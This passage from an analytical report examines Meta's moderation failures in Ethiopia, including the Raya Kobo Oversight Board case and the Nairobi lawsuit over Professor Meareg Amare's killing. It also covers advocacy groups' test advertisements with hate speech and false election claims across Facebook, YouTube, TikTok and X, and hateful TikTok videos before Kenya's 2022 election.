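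Meta told the board that it had put Ethiopia in its highest risk level and treated it as a top-level crisis. It said that a team drawn from several departments met weekly to discuss the risks, that staff audited and refreshed the Amharic software every six months, and that a regional team supplied translations and local context in disputed cases. Meta also told the board that the high-risk status had no effect on how well the classifiers worked. It did not say how many reviewers it had in each language, though people who wrote to the board complained that there were too few. In 2022, Meta's advertising review approved test advertisements containing hate speech in Amharic.

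According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), a commentary critical of the company, David Kaye, then the UN expert on freedom of expression, urged platforms nearly a year before the war to open rapid channels for Ethiopian civil society to report danger. Meta did have "trusted partners", local organisations that can report posts directly to its staff. But some of the Ethiopian partners said that Meta responded complacently, and one recalled staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba also writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals might reduce its measure of interaction between users. It would take more than one internal document to establish that this was the company's motive.

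### The elections of 2021 and 2026

Ethiopia held its delayed general election in June 2021, but no voting took place in Tigray. Meta set up an operations centre for the election and a second one in September to follow developments after the vote. Meta closed each centre in the same month it opened.

The worst danger came when neither centre was open. The post from Raya Kobo went up in late July, after the first centre had closed and before the second opened. The posts about Meareg Amare, the professor whose killing led to the lawsuit in Nairobi, appeared in October, after both had closed. The weekly meetings continued, but an operations centre is meant to catch urgent posts within hours. A company that treats an election as the emergency may withdraw staff just when a disputed result or a war makes posts more dangerous.

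Meta's arrangements for 2021 are public because the Oversight Board asked about them while examining a post. For the general election due in 2026, outsiders depend on what Meta chooses to disclose. By then Meta had cut back proactive detection. Unless it treated Ethiopia as a crisis during the 2026 campaign, a less severe abusive post in Amharic could have stayed up until someone reported it, however good Meta's classifier was. According to Gathimba, the truce in Tigray had collapsed by November 2026.

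### The post from Raya Kobo

In late July 2021 a Facebook user wrote in Amharic that the TPLF had killed and raped women and children in Raya Kobo and other towns in the Amhara region, and that Tigrayan civilians had helped. The user, who was in neither Amhara nor Tigray, cited residents of Raya Kobo. Nearly 5,000 people viewed the post in about a day. In the comments, one person called for revenge and another asked whether "brothers and sisters" were ready to settle the matter.

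The classifier gave the post a score well below the threshold for automatic removal. A person saw it only because Meta was sending reviewers a sample of Amharic posts with both high and low scores to improve the classifier. The software had also predicted that many people would view the post. An Amharic-speaking reviewer removed it as hate speech, and a second reviewer upheld the decision on appeal. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta decided that the post did not target Tigrayans as an ethnic group and that both reviewers had been wrong. It restored the post on August 27 but did not tell the user until September 30.

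The translations help to explain why people who could read the post disagreed about it. In the version by Meta's regional team, Tigrayan "teachers, health professionals and merchants" were leading the rebels to their victims. In an outside translation company's version, the teachers, health workers and merchants were witnesses who accused "the Tigreans, who know the area very well", which comes closer to accusing every Tigrayan in the area. The board concluded that in either case the post meant that Tigrayan civilians had assisted in atrocities.

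In December 2021 the board ordered Meta to take the post down again, this time because it broke Meta's ban on unverifiable rumours that contribute to a risk of imminent violence. Meta had argued that nothing suggested the claims were false or unverifiable, since no fact-checker had examined them. But no fact-checker could have done so, because communications in Amhara were cut off. The board also worried about cumulative effect, citing the international court's judgment on Rwandan media, which held that the effects of repeated calls to violence can build up gradually, even if no single broadcast or post leads directly to a killing.

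The board acknowledged that its ruling could lead Meta to remove true reports of atrocities. Such reports are often unverifiable at first, especially where the authorities have cut the phone lines and kept journalists out, so a survivor's accurate warning could come down for the same reason as a lie. The board answered that this user offered no circumstantial evidence, although the user could have done so without exposing the sources, and gave no specific warning that could have helped anyone. That is a fair description of this post, but a reviewer working through a queue would find it much harder to make the same distinction, particularly as Meta's reviewers recorded only which policy a post broke, not which part of the post broke it or why.

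Better language coverage would not have settled this case. Meta had a classifier, two Amharic-speaking reviewers and a regional team, and it still removed the post, restored it and had to remove it again. Reviewers need to know the language, but they also need a rule that fits the danger. Meta told the board that its special measures for Ethiopia had played no part in the decision.

The board recommended an independent study of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hate speech and dangerous rumours in Ethiopia, including whether Meta's language coverage was adequate. Meta replied that it already did such work, but the Oversight Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024) notes that Meta had published nothing to demonstrate this. That later case concerned a post calling for a hotel in Amhara to be burned down. Meta left the post up until the board drew attention to it. In a third case,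 Meta did remove a wartime threat posted by the Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau. The board agreed with the removal but again found that Meta had to do more in conflicts.

### The posts about Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare Abrha was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. In October 2021, Facebook users began posting that he supported the TPLF. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) reports, from an interview with his son, Abrham Meareg, that the posts falsely accused the professor of funding Tigrayan militants and gave his department and home address. Other users called him a snake. According to Gathimba, who draws on Amnesty International's research, some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly.

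On November 3, 2021, three weeks after the first of these posts, a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him dead outside his house.

Abrham Meareg says he had asked Facebook to take the posts down. By his account in Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024), the company replied eight days after his father's death and more than three weeks after the first report. If that is right, Facebook had the first report for about two weeks while his father was still alive, and its reply was slow even compared with its responses to the later reports from Myanmar.

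### The case in Nairobi

Abrham Meareg filed his December 2022 lawsuit against Meta in Kenya because reviewers in Nairobi handled posts from Ethiopia. They worked for Sama, a contractor whose reviewers have brought separate lawsuits over working conditions. The other claimants are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International who lives in Kenya, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the country's constitution. Facebook users had falsely accused Fisseha of being a TPLF agent, and he says he can't safely return to Ethiopia.

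The claimants argue that Meta breached the Kenyan constitution by leaving up dangerous posts, promoting them through its ranking system and protecting African users less well than users elsewhere. They want the court to order Meta to stop promoting viral hatred, demote incitement to violence, hire enough reviewers in the relevant languages and apologise for the professor's death, according to *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* by Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the claim. They also seek two funds, worth £1.8 billion in total, to compensate victims of hate speech, one for ordinary posts and one for sponsored posts (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025).

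Meta asked the High Court to strike out the case. It argued that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, and that Kenya's constitution does not apply to events in Ethiopia. Sama had stopped reviewing posts for Meta in March 2023. Facebook's users also agree to bring disputes in California, so Meta called the case a contractual dispute presented as a constitutional one. If the court had accepted this last argument, the claimants would have had to sue in California, where the Rohingya case failed, and Meta could have relied on Section 230 again.

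On April 3, 2025, Judge Mugambi rejected Meta's application. The ruling, *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (Kenya Law, 2025), holds that the High Court may consider whether decisions by reviewers in Kenya violated rights outside the country. The judge also referred the case to the Chief Justice, who is to appoint at least three judges to hear it.

Meta can be sued in Kenya, as headlines reported, but at this stage a Kenyan court strikes out only hopeless cases and does not examine the evidence. Mugambi did not decide whether Facebook promoted the posts, whether Meta has a legal duty to remove such material or whether it bears any responsibility for the killing. He also listed the court's power over digital decisions with effects abroad among the weighty questions for the larger bench, so Meta may be able to contest that power again.

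The basis for jurisdiction is also fragile because it depends largely on where the reviewers worked. If Meta moves content review to another country, or to software running on servers elsewhere, people harmed by a later failure will have to find another connection to a court in the region.

Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025) reports that Meta asked for permission to appeal after the ruling. Meta then took the question of jurisdiction to Kenya's Court of Appeal. Foxglove described a hearing in Nairobi in July 2026 and expected the result within months. The claimants also applied to the High Court to add new evidence, and the court scheduled a hearing on Meta's objections for November 12, 2026. Nearly four years after the claim began, no court had heard the evidence on what happened to Meareg Amare.

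### Whether the posts led to the killing

The Nairobi claim is easier to investigate than most claims about Myanmar because it concerns a few posts about one man. The evidence is strongest on what the posts contained. They identified the professor, linked him to the enemy in the war and told strangers where to find him. Comments urging haste show that some readers took the posts as a call to harm him.

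There is less evidence about what Facebook did. The claim that it ignored the reports rests mainly on Abrham Meareg's account, which the company could confirm or refute from its records. The petitioners' lawyers complained that Meta had filed no substantive answer to the petition before asking the court to dismiss it. It is harder to establish that Facebook's ranking system promoted the posts, since posts can also spread widely because people share them. The court would need to know how many viewers came through recommendations to distinguish promotion from sharing.

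The weakest part of the argument is the link between the posts and the killers. Foxglove describes the killers as masked gunmen, and no published evidence shows that they had read the posts. They could have learned his address from Facebook, but colleagues and neighbours would also have known it, and the gunmen would not have needed it if they followed him home. He might also have been in danger without Facebook, since the Oversight Board noted reports that some Ethiopian officials and public figures were themselves spreading hatred of Tigrayans. The murder followed three weeks of threats, which makes a connection plausible but does not prove that the threats caused it.

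The same difficulty affects other deaths. In February 2022 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Observer published accounts from Ethiopian families who said Facebook posts had led to the killing of their relatives. The families may well be right, but these cases cannot show how much a post raised the risk, because reporters who start from killings will not find people who were threatened on Facebook but not attacked.

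Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence For My Father* makes the broader claim that Meta contributed to serious abuses against Tigrayans between 2020 and 2022 through a business model built on collecting data about users and holding their attention. Amnesty also found that Meta had failed to act on repeated warnings from Ethiopian groups and human rights experts, according to Addis Standard's *Amnesty International exposes Facebook’s role in human rights abuses in Ethiopia*. Like Amnesty's Myanmar report, this one makes a finding about responsibility. Amnesty is a formal party with an interest in the Nairobi case, and one of the claimants worked for it, so its conclusions about Meta's responsibility are those of a participant. That is no reason to dismiss its interviews or the posts it collected.

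The claimants could win without proving that the professor would have lived if Facebook had removed the posts. They also argue that publishing private details violated the right to privacy, that ignoring reports was unfair treatment and that giving Africans weaker protection was discrimination. These claims don't depend on what the gunmen had read, and Fisseha's own claim doesn't involve a killing. The larger demand, for compensation to people harmed by violence that users incited on Facebook, would be much harder to carry out, because someone would have to decide which deaths and injuries qualified. Meta's records could show when each report arrived, whether anyone opened it and who saw the posts, but investigators would also have to identify a killer before they could connect a post to that person.

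## Test advertisements containing hate speech and false voting information

Anyone can submit an advertisement to Facebook and see whether the company approves it, whereas only Meta can see how its systems handled the posts about Meareg Amare. Since 2022, campaign groups have submitted test advertisements in at least 11 countries. Some call for violence against an ethnic group, for example, or give voters the wrong election date. Facebook approved every advertisement in the first tests in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kenya. Ten of the advertisements in the Kenyan test were in English, so poor coverage of local languages can't fully explain the approvals.

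### How researchers run a test

Global Witness, a London-based non-profit, ran most of the tests, usually with a partner such as Foxglove or a local group. *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (Global Witness, 2022) describes the first test, in Myanmar, and the procedure has changed little since.

1. Researchers collect real examples. For Myanmar, they took eight statements about the Rohingya from the report of the UN fact-finding mission. For Ethiopia, the researcher Dagim Afewerk Mekonnen gathered 12 of the worst Amharic posts on Facebook, four aimed at each of the three main ethnic groups. For election tests, researchers usually write new statements based on false claims already in circulation.
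2. They turn each example into an advertisement that plainly breaks the platform's rules, generally without code words or hints.
3. They submit it with a publication date well in the future.
4. They record the platform's decision, which usually arrives within a day.
5. They delete the advertisement before it can run, and ask the company for comment.

Researchers use advertisements because they can cancel them before they run, whereas a hateful post would reach people at once. Since Meta says it holds advertisements to an "even stricter" standard, Global Witness infers that Facebook would be even less likely to detect the same words in a post. That inference is too strong, because a stricter standard limits what advertisers may say but doesn't make the software better at recognising violations. Users can also report posts, but not advertisements that haven't run.

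The Ethiopian test even suggests that Facebook moderated posts better than advertisements. People had already reported all 12 examples to Facebook as posts, and seven had disappeared by the time of Global Witness' *Now is the time to kill*. Some users may have deleted their own posts, but Facebook probably removed others and then approved the same words as advertisements.

An approval also doesn't show which part of the review failed. The Burmese and Amharic advertisements were pictures of text, so Facebook's software had to read the letters before it could classify the words. It may have failed at either step.

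### Facebook's decisions

Most of the figures up to January 2023 come from two complaints to the Oversight Board: Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023) and Global Witness and NetLab's *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on repeated failures by Meta* (2023). NetLab is a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The word "then" marks a follow-up test.

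| Country and date | Content | Language | Submitted to Facebook | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, March 2022 | Hate speech | Burmese | 8 | 8 |
| Ethiopia, 2022 | Hate speech | Amharic | 12, then 2 | 12, then 2 |
| Kenya, June–July 2022 | Hate speech | Swahili | 10, then 1 | 10, then 1 |
| Kenya, June–July 2022 | Hate speech | English | 10, then 1 | 10, then 1 |
| Brazil, August 2022 | False election claims | Portuguese | 10 | 10 |
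| Brazil, September 2022 | The August advertisements again | Portuguese | 10 | 4 |
| Brazil, September 2022 | New false election claims | Portuguese | 10 | 5 |
| Brazil, October 2022 | September's new advertisements again | Portuguese | 10 | 5 |
| United States, October 2022 | False election claims | English | 10, then the same 10 | 3, then 2 |
| United States, October 2022 | False election claims | Spanish | 10, then the same 10 | 2, then 5 |
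| United States, November 2022 | Death threats | English | 10 | 9 |
| United States, November 2022 | Death threats | Spanish | 10 | 6 |
| Norway, by March 2023 | Hate speech and disinformation | Norwegian (9), English (3) | 12 | 12 |
| Brazil, January 2023 | Death threats and calls for a coup | Portuguese | 16 | 14 |
| South Africa, June 2023 | Hate speech against migrants | English | 10 | 9 |
| South Africa, June 2023 | Hate speech against migrants | Afrikaans | 10 | 9 |
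| South Africa, June 2023 | Hate speech against migrants | Xhosa | 9 | 9 |
| South Africa, June 2023 | Hate speech against migrants | Zulu | 9 | 9 |
| South Africa, December 2023 | Hate speech against women journalists | English, Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | 40 | 40 |
| India, May 2024 | Hate speech and false election claims | English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada | 22 | 14 |
| Germany, February 2025 | Hate speech | German | 10 | 5 |
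| Brazil, 2026 | False election claims (14), neutral (1) | Portuguese | 15 | 8 |

Global Witness concluded from the early results that Meta put more effort into moderation in the United States than in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kenya or Norway. Cybersecurity for Democracy, its partner at New York University, made a similar argument in its *Summary of findings*. Facebook had approved 20% to 50% of the test advertisements containing false election claims in the United States, depending on the day and the language, but all of those containing hate speech in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kenya.

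These are different kinds of content. When the same partners submitted death threats against American election workers a month later, Facebook approved nine out of ten in English, nearly as many as the ten out of ten it approved in Kenya.

Facebook approved all ten test advertisements containing false election claims in Brazil in August 2022, but only four or five out of ten in September and October, after Global Witness had publicised the first result. In the United States, it approved between two and five out of ten that October. The gap between the two countries was small by then, though it would have been large in August if Facebook was already catching such claims in the United States.

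### English advertisements passed too

According to Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech*, Facebook at first rejected three of the ten English advertisements in Kenya, but for reasons unrelated to hate speech. It then approved revised versions that still contained clear hate speech.

Software trained mostly on American posts may not recognise the names of Kenyan ethnic groups, so it could miss a comparison between a group and an animal. But the advertisements also mentioned beheadings and rape, as WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech* reports, and recognising those requires no knowledge of Kenya. Facebook may have reviewed advertisements aimed at Kenya less carefully in every language, or its review may have been poor at catching violent text anywhere, as the American death threats suggest. To find out which, researchers would need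 to submit the same English text in both countries at the same time.

The South African tests came closer to isolating the effect of language, because the researchers translated the same advertisements. In June 2023, Facebook rejected one advertisement about migrants in English and Afrikaans but approved it in Xhosa and Zulu, according to Global Witness' *We need to kill them* (2023). Weaker software in Xhosa and Zulu would explain this difference, but it appeared with only one advertisement. Facebook approved all the others in every language. In December, it approved all 40 advertisements attacking women journalists, ten in each language.

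The American results don't show a consistent advantage for English either. Facebook caught more of the death threats in Spanish than in English, although the Spanish versions were translations. It did slightly better with false election claims in Spanish on the first attempt, but worse two days later. Facebook may well handle Xhosa or Amharic worse than English, but these tests can't measure the difference because it approved nearly everything in English too.

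### The neutral advertisement in Brazil

The 2022 election tests used only false advertisements. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), published about five weeks before the October 4 presidential election, describes a test that also included a neutral advertisement.

Amnesty's researchers studied political posts in Portuguese on Facebook and X between January and May 2026 and wrote 14 false advertisements based on what they found. Seven gave wrong information about when or how to vote, or who was standing. The other seven made misleading claims about candidates and electoral institutions, including allegations of fraud. A fifteenth advertisement concerned the election but contained nothing false. The researchers submitted all 15 from London and aimed them at Brazilians of voting age. They deliberately left the account's identity unverified, although Meta requires verification for election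 advertising.

Facebook approved eight of the false advertisements. It held the other six and the neutral one, with a notice that they appeared to concern a social issue, an election or politics and could not run until the account holder verified their identity.

Facebook held six of the 14 false advertisements (43%), but it also held the neutral advertisement, which contained nothing false. It was responding to the topic, so the 43% does not measure how well it detected falsehoods. If the account had been verified, Facebook might have rejected all six or none of them. If it had again approved the other eight, a verified advertiser would have got between eight and 14 of the false advertisements approved.

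Facebook missed the false claims in all eight election advertisements it approved. It should have held the advertisements even if the claims had been true, because they came from an unverified account and lacked the "paid for by" label that Meta requires. The researchers had also not declared them as political, a declaration that Brazilian electoral law also requires.

Amnesty found that Facebook seemed better at recognising some kinds of false claim than others. It stopped five of seven advertisements that portrayed political opponents as criminals, traitors or illegitimate, but approved three of four that called for the military to take power. However, every advertisement it stopped was held for identity verification. One may have been easier to recognise as political because it named President Lula, whether or not the claim about him was true.

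A single neutral advertisement is a weak control. A stronger test would pair each false advertisement with a true one on the same subject, such as the wrong election date with the right one, and submit both from a verified account. If Facebook rejected only the false one, that would be evidence that it had detected the falsehood, whereas rejecting or approving both would not be.

Identity checks may also have affected the earlier election tests. Ekklesia (2022) reports that in August 2022 Facebook used its political advertising policy to reject an advertisement that gave Indigenous Brazilians the wrong election date, then approved it six days later without explanation. Global Witness also used unverified accounts in the later Brazilian tests and in the American test of false election claims. Some advertisements in those tests may therefore have been rejected because the accounts were unverified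 rather than because the claims were false. Facebook may have become better at spotting unauthorised political advertisers but not false claims.

Identity checks help against foreign interference, but much less against candidates who have completed them. Ortutay (2022), in *Facebook misses misinformation in Brazilian election ads*, reports that NetLab found more than two dozen advertisements in July 2022 that misled people about voting machines or attacked the machines. Candidates for federal or state legislatures paid for many of them.

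The hate speech tests are less open to this problem, because an advertisement dehumanising an ethnic group need not mention an election and Facebook should reject it whoever pays for it.

### YouTube, TikTok and X

Researchers submitted some of the same advertisements to other platforms. In the table, a dash means that they did not test the platform.

| Country and date | Language | Submitted to each platform | YouTube approved | TikTok approved | X approved |
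|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2022 | English, Spanish | 20 | 0 | 18 | – |
| United States, November 2022 | English, Spanish | 20 | Account suspended | Account suspended | – |
| South Africa, June 2023 | English, Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | 38 | 38 | 38 | – |
| South Africa, December 2023 | English, Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | 40 | 40, of which 21 for limited audiences | 40 | 38 |
| India, February–March 2024 | English, Hindi, Telugu | 48 | 48 | – | – |
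| Germany, February 2025 | German | 10 | – | – | 10 |

YouTube's results are the best evidence that a platform enforces the same rule differently in different countries. In tests run at the same time in October 2022, it rejected every false election advertisement in the United States and banned the channel that hosted them, but approved every similar advertisement in Brazil. It did no better in India 18 months later. *Votes will not be counted* (2024), by Global Witness and the digital rights group Access Now, describes a test there of 16 short texts in three languages. One text falsely gave the voting age as 21, and another told women they could vote by text message. YouTube's policy lists voting by text as an example of a claim it bans, but YouTube approved that advertisement in all three languages, including English.

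However, the researchers gave YouTube less time in India than in the United States. In the United States, YouTube rejected half of the advertisements within a day and the rest over the next few days. In India, the researchers allowed up to a day for review and withdrew the advertisements once YouTube had approved them. Google said that the advertisements had passed only an "initial technical check" and that the researchers had deleted them before the remaining reviews. YouTube might have rejected some of them later. But it rejected none of the 48 on the first day, when it would have rejected about 24 if it had worked as fast as in the United States.

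The two US summaries give slightly different figures for TikTok. According to the first, it approved 90% of the false election claims. A later *Summary of findings* by Cybersecurity for Democracy, on the death threats, puts the approval rate for those claims at 100%. The first figure is probably right, because that summary gives details of the two rejections. TikTok suspended the researchers' account over the death threats, so it seems to have recognised violent language in English more readily than false voting information, the reverse of Facebook's pattern.

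TikTok approved all 40 South African advertisements. In December 2023, according to Global Witness, the company said that its software had correctly flagged them but a human moderator had wrongly overruled it. It also said that its moderators spoke all four languages. If TikTok's account is right, its software worked in Xhosa and Zulu and the fault lay with human review, whereas Global Witness had concluded that automated systems were not fit for purpose and that platforms needed to invest in people. Outsiders can't check TikTok's account because they see only the final decision.

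X's results are also hard to interpret because its test advertisements stayed "scheduled", with no notice of approval. After the researchers published three harmless advertisements, X halted two of the scheduled hateful ones, both in English. X appears to postpone at least part of its review until an advertiser publishes something, so the other 38 may not have passed a full review. Ynetnews' *X and Meta approved antisemitic and anti-Muslim content in Germany* reports that X approved all ten advertisements there, but the same delay may have affected that result.

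European results were mixed as well. Global Witness (2024) reports that YouTube caught 14 of 16 false election advertisements in Ireland before the 2024 European elections, while TikTok caught none. Before the British general election that year, both platforms either rejected all four test advertisements or suspended the accounts. TikTok bans advertisements that refer to elections, so it could have rejected the British ones without assessing whether they were true. Global Witness found more enforcement overall in Europe and the United States than in Africa, Asia and South America, but platforms failed some tests in every region.

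### What a small test can establish

Meta most often objects that the samples are too small and don't represent the advertisements people see. The objection about size is correct when the results are close. If every advertisement of a given kind has the same chance of approval, five approvals out of ten put that chance anywhere between 19% and 81%, at 95% confidence. So if Facebook approved two advertisements in one language and five in another, that wouldn't be enough to rank the two languages.

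A test is more informative when every advertisement is approved. Eight approvals out of eight, as in Myanmar, imply that the chance of approval was between 63% and 100%, and 14 out of 14 in Amharic imply that it was above 76%. The uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because researchers submitted batches from the same account and some advertisements were translations of one another. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a system that catches most open calls for violence.

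Repeated tests in Brazil show that a single approval or rejection is weak evidence of how Facebook moderates advertisements. Researchers submitted the same ten advertisements in September and October 2022, and Facebook approved five each time, but not the same five. The researchers had not changed the text, so something else affected the decisions. Reviewers may have disagreed, or the software may have factored in the account's history or changed between the tests.

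By March 2023, Global Witness had submitted more than 100 test advertisements across its investigations. It says it can't submit many more because Meta doesn't allow it to create the accounts it would need. Meta could run the same test privately with thousands of advertisements in every language it covers, and publish the results.

The second part of Meta's objection, that the advertisements are unrepresentative, matters less because the tests measure whether Facebook can recognise obvious violations, which most real advertisements don't contain. But the tests can't show how common hateful or false advertisements are, or how many people see them. Global Witness itself wrote that it was not suggesting advertising was the main way hate speech spread in Myanmar.

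Because the tests used obvious violations, failing one is stronger evidence about a platform than passing one. A platform that caught all the Amharic test advertisements could still miss coded threats that only local people understand. The Indian advertisements from Ekō, a group that campaigns on corporate accountability, were somewhat closer to ordinary propaganda. Business Insider India reports that they imitated or exaggerated existing Hindu supremacist messages and included some coded references to Muslims. Facebook approved 14 of the 22 within 24 hours, during the period just before voting when Indian law bans election advertising.

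### Checks after an advertisement goes live

Meta suggests that its later reviews might have caught the test advertisements. The tests can't rule this out, because responsible researchers must delete the advertisements before those reviews can take place. Global Witness answers that a plain call for violence can do harm as soon as it appears, so Meta should catch it before publication.

NetLab studied advertisements that actually ran in Brazil. It searched Meta's public library of advertisements for June 26 to July 31, 2022, and found 160 about the integrity of the electoral system, 27 of which attacked it. On August 16, Meta announced that it would prohibit advertisements questioning the legitimacy of the election, although Global Witness says Meta already had this policy. NetLab found 14 more attacks in the second half of August, about 10% of the advertisements it collected on the subject.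 After the riots in Brasília on January 8, 2023, it identified 185 advertisements that had contested the election result, attacked the electoral process or encouraged anti-democratic demonstrations.

These figures show that objectionable advertisements got through the first review in practice. They don't show how long each one ran or whether Meta later stopped it. Researchers also can't calculate a failure rate from them, because the library doesn't show how many similar advertisements Meta rejected before publication.

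### Meta's replies and the evidence of improvement

Meta did not answer Global Witness about Myanmar, but told the Associated Press that it had built a team of Burmese speakers and invested in Burmese-language technology. After the Ethiopian test, it admitted that the advertisements "shouldn't have been approved in the first place". It added that both machines and people make mistakes, and that it had hired more staff with local expertise. A week later, Facebook approved two more hateful advertisements in Amharic.

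The company's reply on Kenya was similar, citing dedicated teams of Swahili speakers and proactive detection. In an account of its election preparations published on July 20, 2022, it said it had acted on more than 37,000 pieces of content in Kenya for hate speech in the six months to April 30. Global Witness then resubmitted one advertisement in Swahili and one in English, and Facebook approved both. Like Facebook's earlier figures for Myanmar, the Kenya figure doesn't show how much hate speech the company missed.

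Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later wrote to the groups about the Kenyan test. Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* quotes his letter, in which he said the pressure had helped Meta's teams "further improve the AI systems used alongside human reviews" so that they could find "the same or similar content" more easily. Clegg also said Meta had removed thousands of pieces of hate speech during the election.

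The phrase "same or similar" leaves it unclear how much Meta had improved. The company might have set its software to recognise close copies of the test advertisements, which would do little to catch new threats worded differently. In the Brazilian retest in September 2022, Facebook approved four of the original ten advertisements and five of ten new ones. If it had only learned to block the original set, it should have approved nearly all of the new one. The change was probably broader, though it may have been a change to identity checks. Kenya had no comparable retest with new advertisements after Clegg's letter.

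In response to the American test, which used death threats, Meta said that its ability to deal with incitement "exceeds that of other platforms". Asked for evidence, it sent quotations from two outside experts. One expert said that the most aggressive statements appeared on fringe platforms, and the other said that TikTok had less staff and experience than Meta. In the test, Facebook had approved 15 of the 20 threats, while YouTube and TikTok had suspended the researchers' accounts. On the Indian test, Meta told Storyboard18 that it couldn't comment because the researchers had deleted the advertisements immediately. It had not answered Amnesty's July 2026 letter by the time Amnesty published its Brazilian results.

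The clearest improvement came in the United States, where Global Witness found better moderation in October 2024 than two years earlier, especially at Facebook, according to Newsday (2024). Oremus (2024) reports that Facebook approved only one of eight false election advertisements, and TikTok told Fortune (2024) that it had wrongly approved four at the first stage of moderation. YouTube approved none, but it rejected only four outright and paused the account until the researchers supplied more verification. Four months later Facebook approved half of Ekō's hateful advertisements in Germany, according to heise online's *Before the election*, and in 2026 it approved eight of Amnesty's 14 false advertisements in Brazil. The advertisements differed, so these results don't prove that Meta improved only in the United States, but Amnesty's test provides no evidence that Brazil was better protected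 in 2026 than in October 2022.

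## Kenya and South Africa: TikTok, reviewers in Nairobi and complaint channels

Kenya held a general election on August 9, 2022, within weeks of Facebook approving test advertisements in Swahili and English that called for ethnic violence. Kenyans had good reason to fear such messages, because more than 1,000 people died in violence after the December 2007 election. Voters were already watching similar material on TikTok, which had faced far less scrutiny in Kenya than Facebook or Twitter.

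### Hateful and doctored videos on TikTok

Madung (2022), in *From Dance App to Political Mercenary*, examined 132 of these videos for the Mozilla Foundation, the charity that owns the maker of Firefox. Madung found them by searching TikTok for election-related phrases and the names of candidates, parties, places and ethnic communities. The videos came from 33 accounts and had more than 4 million views, about 950,000 of which went to just two videos.

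Madung's sample shows that anyone could find problematic political videos on TikTok with a simple search two months before the vote. Because Madung chose the videos for looking problematic, they cannot be used to estimate what share of Kenyan political videos broke TikTok's rules, or how many others TikTok had already removed.

Some of the videos threatened or frightened ethnic groups, especially in the Rift Valley, where similar messages had fed the violence of 2007–08. TikTok banned hate speech and content that incites hate, prejudice or fear. One video, with more than 445,000 views, showed William Ruto, then deputy president and a presidential candidate, speaking at a rally, with the caption "Ruto hates Kikuyus and wants to take revenge come 2022." The caption is in English, so a moderator would not have needed Swahili to read it. But a moderator looking for insults could easily let it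 through, because it presents Ruto as a threat to the Kikuyu, Kenya's largest ethnic group, without insulting them.

Another video imitated a detergent advertisement. The narrator said that UDA, Ruto's party, could remove *madoadoa* (Swahili for spots or stains) such as Kikuyus, Luhyas, Luos and Kambas. The video also showed graphic pictures of past election violence. A moderator who didn't recognise the party or the names of the four ethnic groups might have taken it for a strange parody of an advertisement.

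Madung conceded that it was unclear whether some of these videos met TikTok's definitions of hate or incitement. TikTok's rules on violence also did not mention using past election killings as a threat, though Facebook's did.

Other videos contained fake or doctored material. TikTok prohibited manipulated content that distorts events in a way that could cause harm. Madung found a fake television news bulletin with an invented opinion poll, a fake tweet from Joe Biden and false newspaper front pages, which together had more than 342,000 views. Staff at a Kenyan newspaper could confirm within minutes whether a front page was real, but a moderator abroad would have to know whom to contact.

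One TikTok video showing Kenya in ruins under Ruto was a remake of 2017 videos that showed the same thing under the opposition candidate Raila Odinga. A Texas firm, Harris Media, had produced the originals, allegedly for the ruling Jubilee party. Software that compares new uploads with known videos might have flagged the remake without interpreting any of the words.

Many of the videos had far more views than their accounts had followers, so Madung suspected that TikTok's recommendations had spread them, but he had no data on what appeared in users' feeds.

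### How TikTok's moderators worked, and what TikTok did

Former moderators partly explained to Madung why the videos stayed up. One of them, Gadear Ayed, said TikTok often assigned people to videos in languages they did not understand. She had to review videos in Hebrew without knowing the language, so she could judge only the pictures. She reviewed 1,000 videos a day, which in an eight-hour shift leaves less than 30 seconds for each, and sometimes played them at two or three times normal speed. Moderators could not check whether a video was genuine, so a false video could stay up unless it broke some other rule.

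Ayed did not describe reviewing Kenyan videos, and Madung could not establish how many moderators TikTok had for Kenya. Ayed's account still matters for languages such as Swahili. It shows that a company can employ speakers of a language and yet send a video in that language to someone who doesn't speak it, which a list of supported languages would not reveal.

TikTok told Mozilla Foundation (2022) on June 7, the day before the study came out, that it had taken down several of the videos and accounts. By June 27 it had removed or labelled many of the videos, according to BusinessLIVE's *Rights groups warn over online disinformation before Kenyan polls* (2022). A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company removed election misinformation and promotions of violence, worked with the news agency AFP to check facts in Kenya, and would add an app feature directing users to reliable election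 information. The removals suggest that TikTok found violations once somebody pointed them out, but they don't show whether it then looked for similar videos from other accounts.

After the vote, false posts saying that police had arrested and kidnapped a member of Ruto's alliance also spread without labels on Facebook and Twitter, Mozilla Foundation reported. Facebook had also let politicians place political advertisements in the last two days before the election, when Kenya prohibits campaigning. It could have enforced that ban using the election date and a list of political advertisers, without a better understanding of Swahili.

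### The threat to suspend Facebook

Less than two weeks before the election, Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state body that works to prevent ethnic conflict, threatened to have Facebook blocked. Danvas Makori of the commission told reporters that Facebook had broken Kenyan law by allowing hate speech, incitement and disinformation, and gave Meta a week to comply. CJR's *Facebook, Kenya, and the threat of political violence* (2022) recounts that the commission was responding to the approval of the test advertisements.

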